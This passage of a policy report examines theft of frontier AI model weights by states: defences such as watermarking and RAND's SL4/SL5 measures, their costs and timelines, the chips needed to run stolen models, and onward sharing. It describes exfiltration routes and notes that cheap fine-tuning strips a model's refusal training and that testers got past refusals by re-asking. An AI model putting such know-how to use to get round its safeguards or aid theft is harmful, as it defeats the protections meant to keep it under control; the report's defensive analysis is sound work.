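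Checking takes fairly little computation, since recomputing an existing answer is less work than writing it and a sample is enough. But it only detects theft, unless the company holds back answers until they pass. The scheme also depends on a trustworthy checking server and on logs that nobody can alter. An intruder who has taken over the machines that run the model may be able to reach the server and logs too, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the checking server almost entirely disconnected from those machines.

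### Marking the weights

A watermark may show where a stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues hid a short code in one layer of a small model's weights. The code recorded the time and the server that held the copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it perfectly after further training. They did not test whether someone who knew about the code could remove it.

They consider watermarking the most attractive of the defences they tried, because it is cheap and reasonably robust. It would help a company trace weights that a thief had sold or published, and close the route the thief used. But reading the mark requires access to the stolen copy, which an intelligence service running the model in its own data centre will not give. Watermarks are therefore unlikely to reduce the number of states that gain a model by theft.

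Their other two defences were less effective. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. They also tried continually rearranging the weights, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. A capable attacker could partly undo the rearrangement, although recovering a whole model this way was much harder than recovering one layer.

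### Routes that avoid the network

The calculations so far assume that the weights leave through the data centre's internet connection. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, a 2024 post by Adam Karvonen, points out that they can also leave physically, for example on a hard drive that someone carries out. At one gigabyte a second, a person could copy two terabytes onto a portable drive in about half an hour. Limits on network traffic don't affect this, so a service with a suitable insider may not need to extract the weights slowly over the network. A limit also protects only the copies behind it, so a thief may prefer a backup that can be copied out faster.

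An intruder could also secretly run the model on the laboratory's own computers without copying the weights out. Greenblatt thought this considerably less harmful than losing the weights, though still serious. A state doing this could use the model without the usual safeguards, but only until the laboratory found the intrusion and shut it out. The state would therefore not control the model as a capable actor does.

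## What protection against states would take

The leading laboratories were reportedly at or just below SL3 in late 2026, so they have yet to do most of the work of keeping states out. RAND's 2024 study lists measures for SL4 and SL5 that cover staff, buildings and company politics as well as software.

### Getting to SL4

A company would have to give far fewer people access to the weights. In his forecast, Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees of a leading American company worked with the weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. RAND's limits are much lower, even at SL3. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights under a strict output limit, up to 50 may work with them on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. At SL4 the company also monitors the people who still have direct access, occasionally tests their integrity and, if it can, gets help from counterintelligence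 agencies. It also vets its investors, because an investor could press it to relax its security.

The weights move into what RAND calls a protected setup, which can be a single machine or a whole data centre. Its few outside connections all pass through specialised hardware too simple to run an intruder's code. Staff remove cameras and Wi-Fi parts from the machines, fill the USB ports with epoxy and leave their phones outside. Laboratories that run their models mostly on rented machines may struggle to meet these conditions. RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't, though a more customised service might.

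The physical connections also cap how much data can leave. RAND suggests, as an example, a yearly limit of 5 per cent of the size of the weights, or 100 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. A thief who compressed the file sixteenfold and used the whole allowance would need 15 months to copy it out. RAND advises companies to set limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller than it is, which would lengthen the same theft to more than 12 years.

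Inside the protected setup, confidential computing should guard the weights while the model runs. The accelerator generates a secret key that never leaves it, uses the key to decrypt the weights, and runs only code that the company has audited and signed. That code outputs only the model's answers.

RAND also recommends a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state hackers, with a veto over products and working practices that weaken security. It recommends that any change to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours for review. Without that delay, an intruder who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

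### Getting to SL5

At SL5, RAND recommends keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and staff regularly inspect every device for drilled holes, swapped cables and hidden electronics. The company writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community, and follows a similar rule for hardware. Executives and staff who handle sensitive material get bodyguards and counterintelligence support, which makes it harder for a foreign service to threaten them.

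RAND would let at most 50 gigabytes a month leave the isolated network, after several people have reviewed each transfer. The cap alone would not be enough, because a two-terabyte model compressed sixteenfold is 125 gigabytes, which a thief who controlled the whole allowance could remove in two and a half months. The reviewers would also have to notice that a disk contains something it shouldn't.

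Security also comes before keeping the service running. If a fault shuts down the model, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to find the cause, even while customers are waiting. The company also has no backup way to decrypt the weights, so if it loses its keys, it permanently loses that copy. Most businesses design their systems to avoid such outages and losses.

### Why a popular service is hard to isolate

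A model that answers millions of people must send out a great deal of data, and a thief can hide stolen weights in that traffic or make them look like it. RAND's example of a yearly cap on outgoing data fits such a service badly. It would allow 180 gigabytes a year for a 3.6-terabyte model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the text output of a group of 72 busy GPUs at 1.4 megabytes a second, which would use up that allowance in about a day and a half. The company would have to raise the cap, compress its answers severely or give up most of its customers. RAND did say that setting the right limit needed more research.

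For SL5, RAND proposed a new kind of hardware security module that would hold the weights themselves. Banks and phone makers already use these modules, chips that keep a secret key inside and perform operations with it on request. The new version would answer requests and allow limited further training, but it would have no function for copying the weights out and would be built to resist physical tampering. RAND cited the secret keys that certificate authorities use to vouch for websites as evidence that an organisation can use a very sensitive secret constantly without exposing it.

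A model is much harder to protect this way than a key, because a key is tiny and a frontier model's weights are spread over many accelerators that exchange data at high speed. Many such modules would have to work together without slowing the model too much. RAND knew of no implementation in 2024, and it left open how the modules would share weights during training and how to stop someone from working out the weights from the model's answers. It concluded that SL5 was not possible at the time, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to put all the measures in place.

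The Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 to give American laboratories the option of SL5, has since taken a different approach. Its co-leader, Thiergart (2025), asked in *Security* whether a company at SL5 could still serve a model at all. The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), allows no publicly accessible systems on the protected network. It is meant for a company's internal work, chiefly at a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that at that stage a model's value comes increasingly from research inside the company and less from serving customers.

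That argument may turn out to be right, but current laboratories earn part of their income by selling access to their strongest models. A company could compromise by locking up its newest model and selling an older one from ordinary servers, but an intelligence service would then steal the older one. If that model were six months behind, a state running it would still count as a capable actor under a nine-month definition of "near the frontier", though not for long. Protecting only the best model therefore prevents fewer states from becoming capable actors than it seems to.

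### The cost to research

Much of the software researchers ordinarily use doesn't meet these requirements. RAND noted that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work give users full access to the weights, which violates even SL3's rules. Popular machine-learning platforms probably wouldn't pass SL4's software review because they depend on so much outside code, so a company would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own.

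Thiergart and colleagues try to preserve some speed by dividing the isolated network in two. A small inner part, the weight enclave, contains the weights and as little software as possible. Nobody may write and run code there interactively, and staff must test and sign every program before it goes in. Researchers, and AI models doing research, can experiment more freely in the larger outer part, which has no direct access to the weights. Hardware limits how much data can pass from the inner part to the outer one. To stay under that limit, the company could remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or have the strongest model send out only a plan for weaker models to carry out.

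Each enclave must be in one building, and any transfer above the cap must go on encrypted disks. Companies that train a model across several sites constantly send large updates between them, so the rule might make such training impossible. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that the sites could exchange updates once a day by courier. They leave open whether encrypted long-distance cables could be secure enough to make the rule unnecessary.

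Government methods would be more disruptive. Thiergart thinks that American security clearances take too long for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens, and that strict limits on what colleagues may tell one another would slow the work too much. Few engineers want to move to a remote site beside the data centre. The draft instead proposes a private system that sorts staff into five levels of trust. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and even they must go in pairs. The draft expresses doubt that companies can vet people well enough on their own. They have no access to intelligence files, and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research pointed out in a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that employment law restricts what they can ask job candidates.

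RAND gave no figure for the cost of SL5. In February 2024 Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team, offered what he called a rough guess that it would take about a third of a company's AI budget. At OpenAI, a third would have been well over $1.5 billion that year, since the company spent around $5 billion on computing for research alone.

### Progress on hardware

Confidential computing has advanced since 2024, when RAND's experts thought it promising but not ready. Nvidia now sells accelerators that encrypt data on the way to and from the processor and block unauthorised programs from reading the chip's memory. But the weights sit in that memory unencrypted, because encrypting them would slow every calculation too much, according to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026). Someone who attaches probes to the hardware could therefore still read them. The paper estimates that confidential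 computing makes a model respond about 10 to 20 per cent more slowly, and says that most companies run their models without it.

One defence, published in June 2026, is a program that scrambles where the weights sit in memory. Models normally load their weights in long, orderly blocks, so a thief who copies the raw memory can work out which number belongs where. After scrambling, the thief gets only disordered fragments. The program needs no new hardware, and in tests, open-weight models using it ran at close to normal speed.

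Scrambling could frustrate a dishonest employee of a cloud provider or another customer on the same machines. It would not stop an intruder who had taken control of the server that runs the model, since that server stores the map of where everything is. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe their aim as making theft harder. Hackers like those behind the SolarWinds attack would target that server.

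Thiergart and colleagues also find gaps in the commercial chips. The memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators relies partly on the separate processor that controls them, and manufacturers don't claim their chips resist physical attack. The paper points to a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the controlling processor. Chip makers take years to develop new security features, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to ask while the makers are still designing the chips.

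The *AI Security Priorities* agenda of July 2026 also shows that much of this work is unfinished. More than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked work on AI security by importance. The agenda lists confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, and describes the module as something to design and build. This suggests that two years after RAND proposed the module, no laboratory could buy a finished one. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, is also a senior author of the agenda, so its support for the module is not wholly independent.

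### What the US government has done

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. That December, Congress passed a defence authorisation act directing the Pentagon to draw up a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and to build it into contracts. The framework is to cover theft and insider threats, among other risks. Because it applies through contracts, it would not bind a laboratory that doesn't sell to the Pentagon.

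The work on data-centre standards has gone to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In July 2026 NIST released a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, written with help from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In it, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and look for threats that the existing guidance misses. They cover only the computing systems, leaving buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate effort. The draft is groundwork for later guidelines, which will be voluntary for private companies.

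At a NIST (2026) workshop that month, speakers presented the Task Force's SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI. The Task Force wrote its draft as additions to NIST's main catalogue of security controls, which many organisations already follow, so a federal standard could easily adopt parts of it. Its team is also building mock SL5 data centres with frontier laboratories, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed to the draft, though Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors don't necessarily endorse it. These efforts have so far produced specifications and prototypes, which won't make a laboratory's weights safer until it builds what they describe.

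### How long it would take

Published estimates run from one year to about five.

| Who and when | Estimate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | about 12 months from SL3 to SL5 | the government makes it a top priority after China steals a model; AI systems are better than any human at cybersecurity |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | within three years, ideally one or two | laboratories, cloud companies and government work together |
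| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | ready by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to switch on | work on buildings and chips starts now |
| Ladish, February 2024 | as long as five years for some of the research | ordinary commercial incentives are not enough |

Thiergart's two entries are goals. Her group exists to persuade laboratories to start early, and may have chosen dates that seem achievable. Ladish attributed his five-year figure to RAND and said he didn't know enough to judge it. In its final study, RAND wrote only that some of the work might take years.

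Two of Dean's workshop polls also concerned SL5. Respondents broadly agreed that companies would probably need government help to reach it, and showed some agreement that it would take top-priority government support and more than six months. Six months is a lower limit, so the result is consistent with either one year or five.

The estimates differ mainly because they describe different projects. Dean's scenario starts at SL3, with a government willing to spend whatever is needed. He also assumes that AI does most of the research by then, so the company can cut the staff who know its latest methods from about 2,000 to about 100 with little loss. That would remove one of the hardest obstacles. A company that still needed 1,000 researchers with daily access to the weights couldn't complete the project in a year without nearly stopping its research.

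His goal is also narrower, since it covers only thefts completed within two months. A tight upload limit on an isolated network does much to prevent those thefts, even with ordinary chips. RAND's SL5 also requires formally verified hardware, trusted suppliers and, for any model that serves the public, modules that nobody has built. Government money cannot cut the time it takes to design a new chip to a few months.

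The Task Force's six months covers only the switch, after years of preparation. Thiergart and colleagues published the slowest items first because a laboratory cannot add them in a hurry. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by an AI policy institute that drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, argues that security is simpler and cheaper to include in a building at the start than to add later, which is sometimes impossible. Companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres, so each year of delay adds more buildings designed without that security.

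A laboratory that starts from SL3 in early 2027 could therefore plausibly reach SL5 in one year only if it isolates a model for internal use and gets emergency government support, which current federal standards work doesn't provide. Without an emergency, three years looks more realistic for the same goal. Serving a frontier model to the public at SL5 could take five years or longer, because the modules it depends on have yet to be invented. SL4 should come sooner, since RAND thought most SL4 measures were possible with existing technology, but SL4's output limits would still conflict with running a large public service.

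### Whether any defence would hold

Past thefts give some support to the RAND experts who thought that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure contractors first. They also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including the forms in which applicants for security clearances list their debts and foreign contacts. The victims in both cases had strong reasons to protect this information. According to IAPS, foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

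Weights are easier to protect than aircraft designs or personnel records, and IAPS calls them uniquely defensible because of their large size. Ladish considers the problem solvable without new fundamental science, although he thinks a determined top state can currently compromise almost any target. The past thefts show that secrecy fails when thousands of people and many contractors need the secret. They are weaker evidence about weights kept in a locked room with 30 authorised people and a low-bandwidth connection.

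It is hard to prove whether a company could protect its weights from a state. Private testers cannot recruit spies inside the company, threaten its staff or sabotage a supplier, so a company that defeats them still doesn't know how it would fare against China. Ladish proposes bringing in government hackers, who come closest to the real attacker. But if they failed, that would show only that one service, limited in time and by law, didn't succeed. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a national strategy for deterring states from theft and sabotage above everything else, so they seem unwilling to rely on defences alone.

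### Who would pay

A company compares the cost of security with its own losses. Write *c* for the cost, Δ*p* for the reduction in the chance of theft, *L* for the company's loss and *S* for the loss to everyone else. The company gains from the spending only if

$$c < \Delta p \times L$$

while the public as a whole gains if

$$c < \Delta p \times (L + S)$$

IAPS argues that private firms probably spend too little on preventing breaches because they don't bear all the harm, including the harm to national security. As a hypothetical illustration, suppose that hardening costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points, and that a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion. Hardening would save the company an expected $0.4 billion, so the company would lose money by paying for it, even though the expected savings to society, including the company,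 would be $2.4 billion.

Theft by an intelligence service is an especially bad case because *L* could be close to zero while *S* is large. A criminal or a rival might sell the model and take customers from the company, but a service that runs it in secret takes none, and the company might never learn of the theft. Reputation and government contracts give companies some reason to prevent theft. Ladish thought these incentives might be enough for SL3, and for SL4 at some companies, but not for SL5.

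Competition makes this worse, because a company that pays for SL5 alone falls behind its rivals, and an intelligence service can steal a similar model from one of them. A common standard would deal with both problems. IAPS suggests that governments could require companies to meet one before selling to them or getting permission to export chips. Thiergart proposes cheaper power or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach SL4 or SL5. *AI Security Priorities* calls for public funding of security measures that companies cannot justify commercially.

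Ladish goes further and favours a partnership in which the government supplies guards, vetting and hackers to test the defences, while engineers at the companies run the systems. Fewer, larger projects would also leave fewer targets. He opposes a full government takeover because the government has been hacked repeatedly and struggles to pay the best engineers, and because most of the leading defensive specialists work for technology companies. He also fears giving any government exclusive control of such a powerful technology.

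## What a thief needs in order to use stolen weights

To become a capable actor, an intelligence service that has stolen a model's weights must load them into a working program, connect that program to its own tools and run it on enough accelerators to serve a large organisation. RAND named two needs, the model's architecture and computing power for inference. There are several smaller ones, but public software meets most of them. For most states, the chips are by far the hardest part.

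### What the file comes without

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so the program that runs it has to divide the weights among many chips and combine their results. Laboratories write their own serving software to do this quickly. A thief can instead download vLLM or SGLang, free programs that companies already use to run open-weight models with hundreds of billions of parameters. These might run the stolen model more slowly than the laboratory's software, in which case the thief would need more chips for the same work.

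The program also has to follow the model's architecture. A weights file usually stores its numbers in labelled blocks. The labels and sizes of the blocks show how many layers the model has and how wide they are, but not every formula that the model applies between blocks. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish these details for strong models of their own, which gives a thief's engineers a good starting guess. They can then test variations and rule out badly wrong formulas, because those produce gibberish.

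A slightly wrong formula is harder to spot than a badly wrong one. When Google released its Gemma models in 2024, it also published a technical description and code, yet outside programmers still found mistakes in the public versions that made the answers worse. A thief could make similar mistakes and never learn that its copy was weaker than the original. If the laboratory sells access to the model, the thief can put the same questions to both copies and compare the answers, but it can't do this with an unreleased model.

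The model also needs its tokenizer, a small file that converts text into the code numbers the model works with and back again. The laboratory's servers must hold the tokenizer and the serving code as well as the weights, and both are tiny by comparison, so an intruder who can copy the weights from those servers can probably take everything. A thief who gets only a backup of the weights would lack the other two. If the developer relied on several unpublished inventions, working them out from the weights alone could take years.

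Laboratories also surround their models with programs that let them search the web, run code and keep working on a task for hours. These programs are easier to replace. OpenAI has published the source code of the command-line version of Codex, its coding agent, and there are many free alternatives. An intelligence service would have to build part of this itself anyway, to connect the model to the service's own files and hacking tools.

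All this takes engineers, perhaps a few dozen with experience of running large models. Russia has them, since Sber, a state-controlled bank, trains its own language models, which takes more skill than running someone else's. Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026) reports a claim by Sber's head, Herman Gref, that Russian companies lag Chinese ones only in computing capacity, though he has an obvious reason to blame the hardware. A state with no such company would have to recruit abroad or train people, which could take months, and the stolen model would become outdated in the meantime.

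The file still doesn't explain the laboratory's methods. But Banerjee writes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post on thieves' motives, that if a laboratory had trained the model on its internal documents, the thief could ask the model for them.

### Removing the safeguards

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. A thief doesn't run the checking programs. The stolen weights still contain the refusal training, but a little further training removes its effect. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on one GPU for less than $200. Afterwards it refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests on two standard tests.

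Although frontier models are large and developers have looked for ways to make refusals harder to remove, the cost of retraining a stolen model to remove them would still be trivial for a government. But cheap retraining can't easily add knowledge that the developer kept out of the training text, such as details of dangerous viruses. A thief who wants help with biological weapons might therefore gain less than one who wants help with hacking, which relies on the programming skill that developers sell.

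### How many chips a stolen model takes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. The H200, an Nvidia accelerator that went on sale in 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill about 15 of them. Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so running one copy of the model would take two servers, with about 250 gigabytes left for the requests in progress. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the two servers would cost about half a million dollars, which any government could afford.

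Running a thousand copies of the model would take 16,000 chips, which would cost about half a billion dollars. Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the number of chips needed.

| Bits per parameter | File size | H200 chips for the weights | Chips for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 15, so two servers | 16,000 |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 8, so one server | 8,000 |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 4, so half a server | 4,000 |

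Compression reduces the memory a model needs, but it saves less for a thief with many users, because the chips still have to do much of the same arithmetic for each answer. It also usually makes the model somewhat less capable. A thief with older chips would need more of them. The A100, released in 2020, has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the two-terabyte file would take 25, or four servers.

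One copy of a model can work on many requests at once, which makes it hard to judge how many copies an intelligence service needs. In early 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that it had served its main models for a day on about 1,800 Nvidia chips, producing 168 billion tokens. At 20 tokens a second per answer, that is an average of nearly 100,000 answers in progress at once. If a stolen frontier model took ten times as much computing per token, which is only an assumption, the same chips could keep almost 10,000 AI agents working day and night, almost ten times the 1,000 people in RAND's OC5 operation.

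How many chips a service needs depends on the work. For hacking and analysis, it might get most of what it wanted from one or two thousand, and 16,000 would be ample. Reading a whole country's messages takes far more, though a government could use a smaller open-weight model for most of it and save the stolen one for the hard cases. A service with 16 chips can run the model, but that doesn't make it a capable actor, because it can handle at most a few hundred tasks at once, too few to change what a large organisation can do.

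AI research needs the most computing power. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model could be especially valuable to a lagging country if it sped up the country's own research, but testing ideas would still take chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts chips in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power relative to Nvidia's H100. OpenAI used about 1.74 million at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million. OpenAI divided its computing that year roughly evenly between research and serving about a billion users. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the 16,000 H200s in the example are less than 2 per cent of what OpenAI had for research alone.

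### Which governments have the chips

The industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million were running. A thousand copies of the stolen model would need 0.1 per cent of those running, but the chips are unevenly spread. As of May 2025, the United States held about three-quarters of the computing power in large GPU clusters and China 15 per cent, while Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputers, played marginal roles (Epoch AI). Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Clusters*, estimate that these data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, though they believe the overall distribution is representative.

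*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, surveyed where the big public cloud companies had installed GPUs. It separated countries with chips suited to training advanced models from those with chips better suited to running them, and found that many countries had neither. A thief needs only chips that can run the stolen model, so the survey suggests that more states could use stolen weights than a list of the largest clusters does. But the chips in a cloud region usually belong to a foreign company, which could notice an unusual customer or shut the machines down. A government could seize the chips, but everyone would then know.

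Private companies owned 80 per cent of the computing power in known clusters in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019, according to Pilz and colleagues. An intelligence service therefore usually needs a company's cooperation, which Beijing and Moscow can compel more easily than most governments.

| Computing a government could use | States | What it means for a stolen two-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
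| Ample | China | thousands of copies |
| Ample or soon to be, but dependent on American supply | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | thousands of copies, until Washington finds out |
| Some | Russia, Britain, France, Israel, India | tens to hundreds of copies now, more if it takes chips from other users |
| Little | Iran, North Korea | probably a few copies |

The table is a judgement, since no public source measures what an intelligence service could commandeer.

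China already has enough chips to run stolen weights, so export controls can't stop it from doing so, though they make it harder for China to train models that compete with America's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the leading chips sold, or about a million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled or rented ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts smuggled chips at 290,000 to 1.6 million through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Even without the smuggled chips, China would need under 2 per cent of its stock to run a thousand copies of a stolen model. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November 2026, but by then several Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has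 Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Ten thousand H200s would hold 625 copies.

Russia's capacity is much harder to judge. Its supercomputers use outdated GPUs and it makes no advanced chips, according to Charter 97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian version of a Reuters report. Deliveries of GPU servers through unofficial import channels fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, by an industry estimate in CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). But Russia still has the servers that arrived in 2024. It also has Chervonenkis, a Yandex supercomputer from 2021 with 1,592 A100 chips, which would hold nearly 50 copies of the two-terabyte model, or almost 100 at half the size. Russia could therefore run a stolen model for its best hackers today. To run a thousand copies, it would have to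 take most of Sber's and Yandex's modern chips, smuggle in more or borrow from China.

Electricity is less of a problem for a thief than for an AI industry. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 16,000 chips would draw about 17 megawatts. Russian data centres of all kinds have a capacity of about 1,800 megawatts, according to Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi*. But Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex sites in October 2026 and disabled 11 per cent of that capacity, and repairs may take up to six months. Russian companies are considering underground sites, which would cost 40 per cent more, but that would be a minor expense for one small hall running a stolen model.

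The Gulf states can get enough chips to run a stolen model, but they depend on the United States for them. The United Arab Emirates is building a campus with a planned capacity of 5,000 megawatts, and in July 2026 Washington let G42 and Core42, its two main AI computing companies, buy advanced American chips without a licence. That permission runs out on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or win renewed approval, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain planned to start with 18,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which have about twice the memory of an H200 and could hold more than 2,000 copies of the model. But both countries need American chips every year, and American companies will run much of the Emirati campus. If either country were caught with stolen American weights, it could lose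 access to computing worth far more to it than the model.

No public source measures AI computing in Iran or North Korea. Arms embargoes bar both countries from buying advanced American chips, and neither makes its own. The $1.5 billion that North Korea stole from Bybit would buy 16,000 chips three times over, but smugglers who can deliver a few servers would struggle to deliver the 2,000 needed to hold that many chips unnoticed. Either country could plausibly run a handful of copies of a stolen model.

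### Renting instead of owning

A state without chips could rent them abroad through a front company, but the United States has tightened the rules on this. From 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other embargoed countries (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). A supplier must also ask who owns the data centre's customers, and if the data centre won't answer, the supplier is legally presumed to know of a forbidden use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

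Still, 750 H200s would hold 46 copies of the stolen model, so a company from an embargoed country could rent enough for a small operation and stay under the limit. An intelligence service would also hide its nationality. Its bigger worry would be its dependence on the data center's operator, who could inspect the machines, cut the power or alert the US government.

The same rule repealed a licence requirement, adopted in January 2025 but never enforced, for exporting the most advanced model weights. Spies would have ignored the requirement, but its repeal leaves chips as the main thing the United States can use export law to withhold from a thief or anyone the thief gives the weights to.

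### How one theft could serve several states

A thief can copy stolen weights for free and give them to a state that lacks a strong intelligence service. The spread of nuclear technology is a close parallel. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch company, took designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Pakistan used them for its own bomb, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which didn't have to steal it themselves.

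A thief can also lose the weights it stole. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from America's National Security Agency. Within months, hackers whom Western governments linked to North Korea and Russia used one of the tools in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which damaged computers around the world. An intelligence service that stores stolen weights at several sites could lose them too. It might guard them less well than its own secrets, because they came from a foreign company that still has them.

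A state that steals a model's weights has good reasons not to share them. The model helps it more when its rivals don't have it, and an ally's hackers might use it against the thief. Banerjee points out that a laboratory could train a secret phrase into its model that makes any copy respond in a recognisable way, so a thief who published the model or sold access to it would probably give itself away. The diplomatic consequences could be serious, and the laboratory would tighten its security. Banerjee thinks the attacker might have only one chance to steal a model, though he adds that it might well have many.

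Stolen weights also get harder to keep secret as more governments hold them. Suppose each government with a copy has a 5 per cent chance a year of letting it leak. The chance of no leak in two years would be about 90 per cent with one government and about 60 per cent with five.

States also have reasons to share stolen weights, though weaker ones. Russia might share them to repay North Korea for soldiers and shells, or to help Iran tie down American forces. China might pass a model to Russia so that Russia, rather than China, makes trouble for Washington. A state might also sell the weights. Banerjee guesses that some countries might pay more than $100 million, though he doubts the weights have much resale value when open-weight models are only a few months behind. He expects only countries racing to build advanced AI to buy, which seems too narrow, because a government might also buy if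 it fears that an American company will cut off its access.

A shortage of chips limits onward spread more than the thief's caution does. North Korea and Iran are among the most likely to receive stolen weights from Moscow or Beijing, but they have the least computing power to run them. The thief could instead run the model and let them send in requests. This would give them much of the benefit but would not make them capable actors, because the thief would still control the model. For illustration, suppose a theft has an even chance of success, a successful thief shares the file with each of four friendly governments with a probability of 10 per cent, and half of those governments have enough chips to run it. On average, sharing would add 0.1 capable states, compared with 0.5 from the thief itself.

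Publishing the stolen weights would add the largest number of capable states, because every government with chips and engineers could then download the model. An intelligence service has little reason to publish while the model is still near the frontier. Once it had a better model of its own, it might publish the stolen one to hurt the American company that sells it or to hide where the file came from. An insider or a hacktivist who believes AI should be free has no such reason to wait. Such a thief is less likely to get past a laboratory's defences but would need no chips. The states that gained would include Britain, France and India, which might never have risked the theft.

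## What theft adds beyond open models and copying by other means

Stolen weights can turn a state into a capable actor only if they are clearly better than what it could get more easily. Any government with enough chips can download and run a strong open-weight model today. If a country has good AI laboratories, its companies can also train their own models on the answers of American ones (distillation), or its spies can steal American researchers' methods.

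### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, but the scores are too imprecise to show that the gap has grown. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Each score has a confidence interval more than ten points wide.

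Newer estimates of the lag for individual skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI, scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture.

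In July 2026, Britain's AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models of four months before. On "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out,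 but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

An intelligence service cares more about long operations than short puzzles, so seven months is probably a better estimate of its gain from theft than four.

Open-weight models can already do useful work for a hacking team. According to Epoch AI, in October 2026 GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Refusals are only a small obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

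### How quickly a stolen model ages

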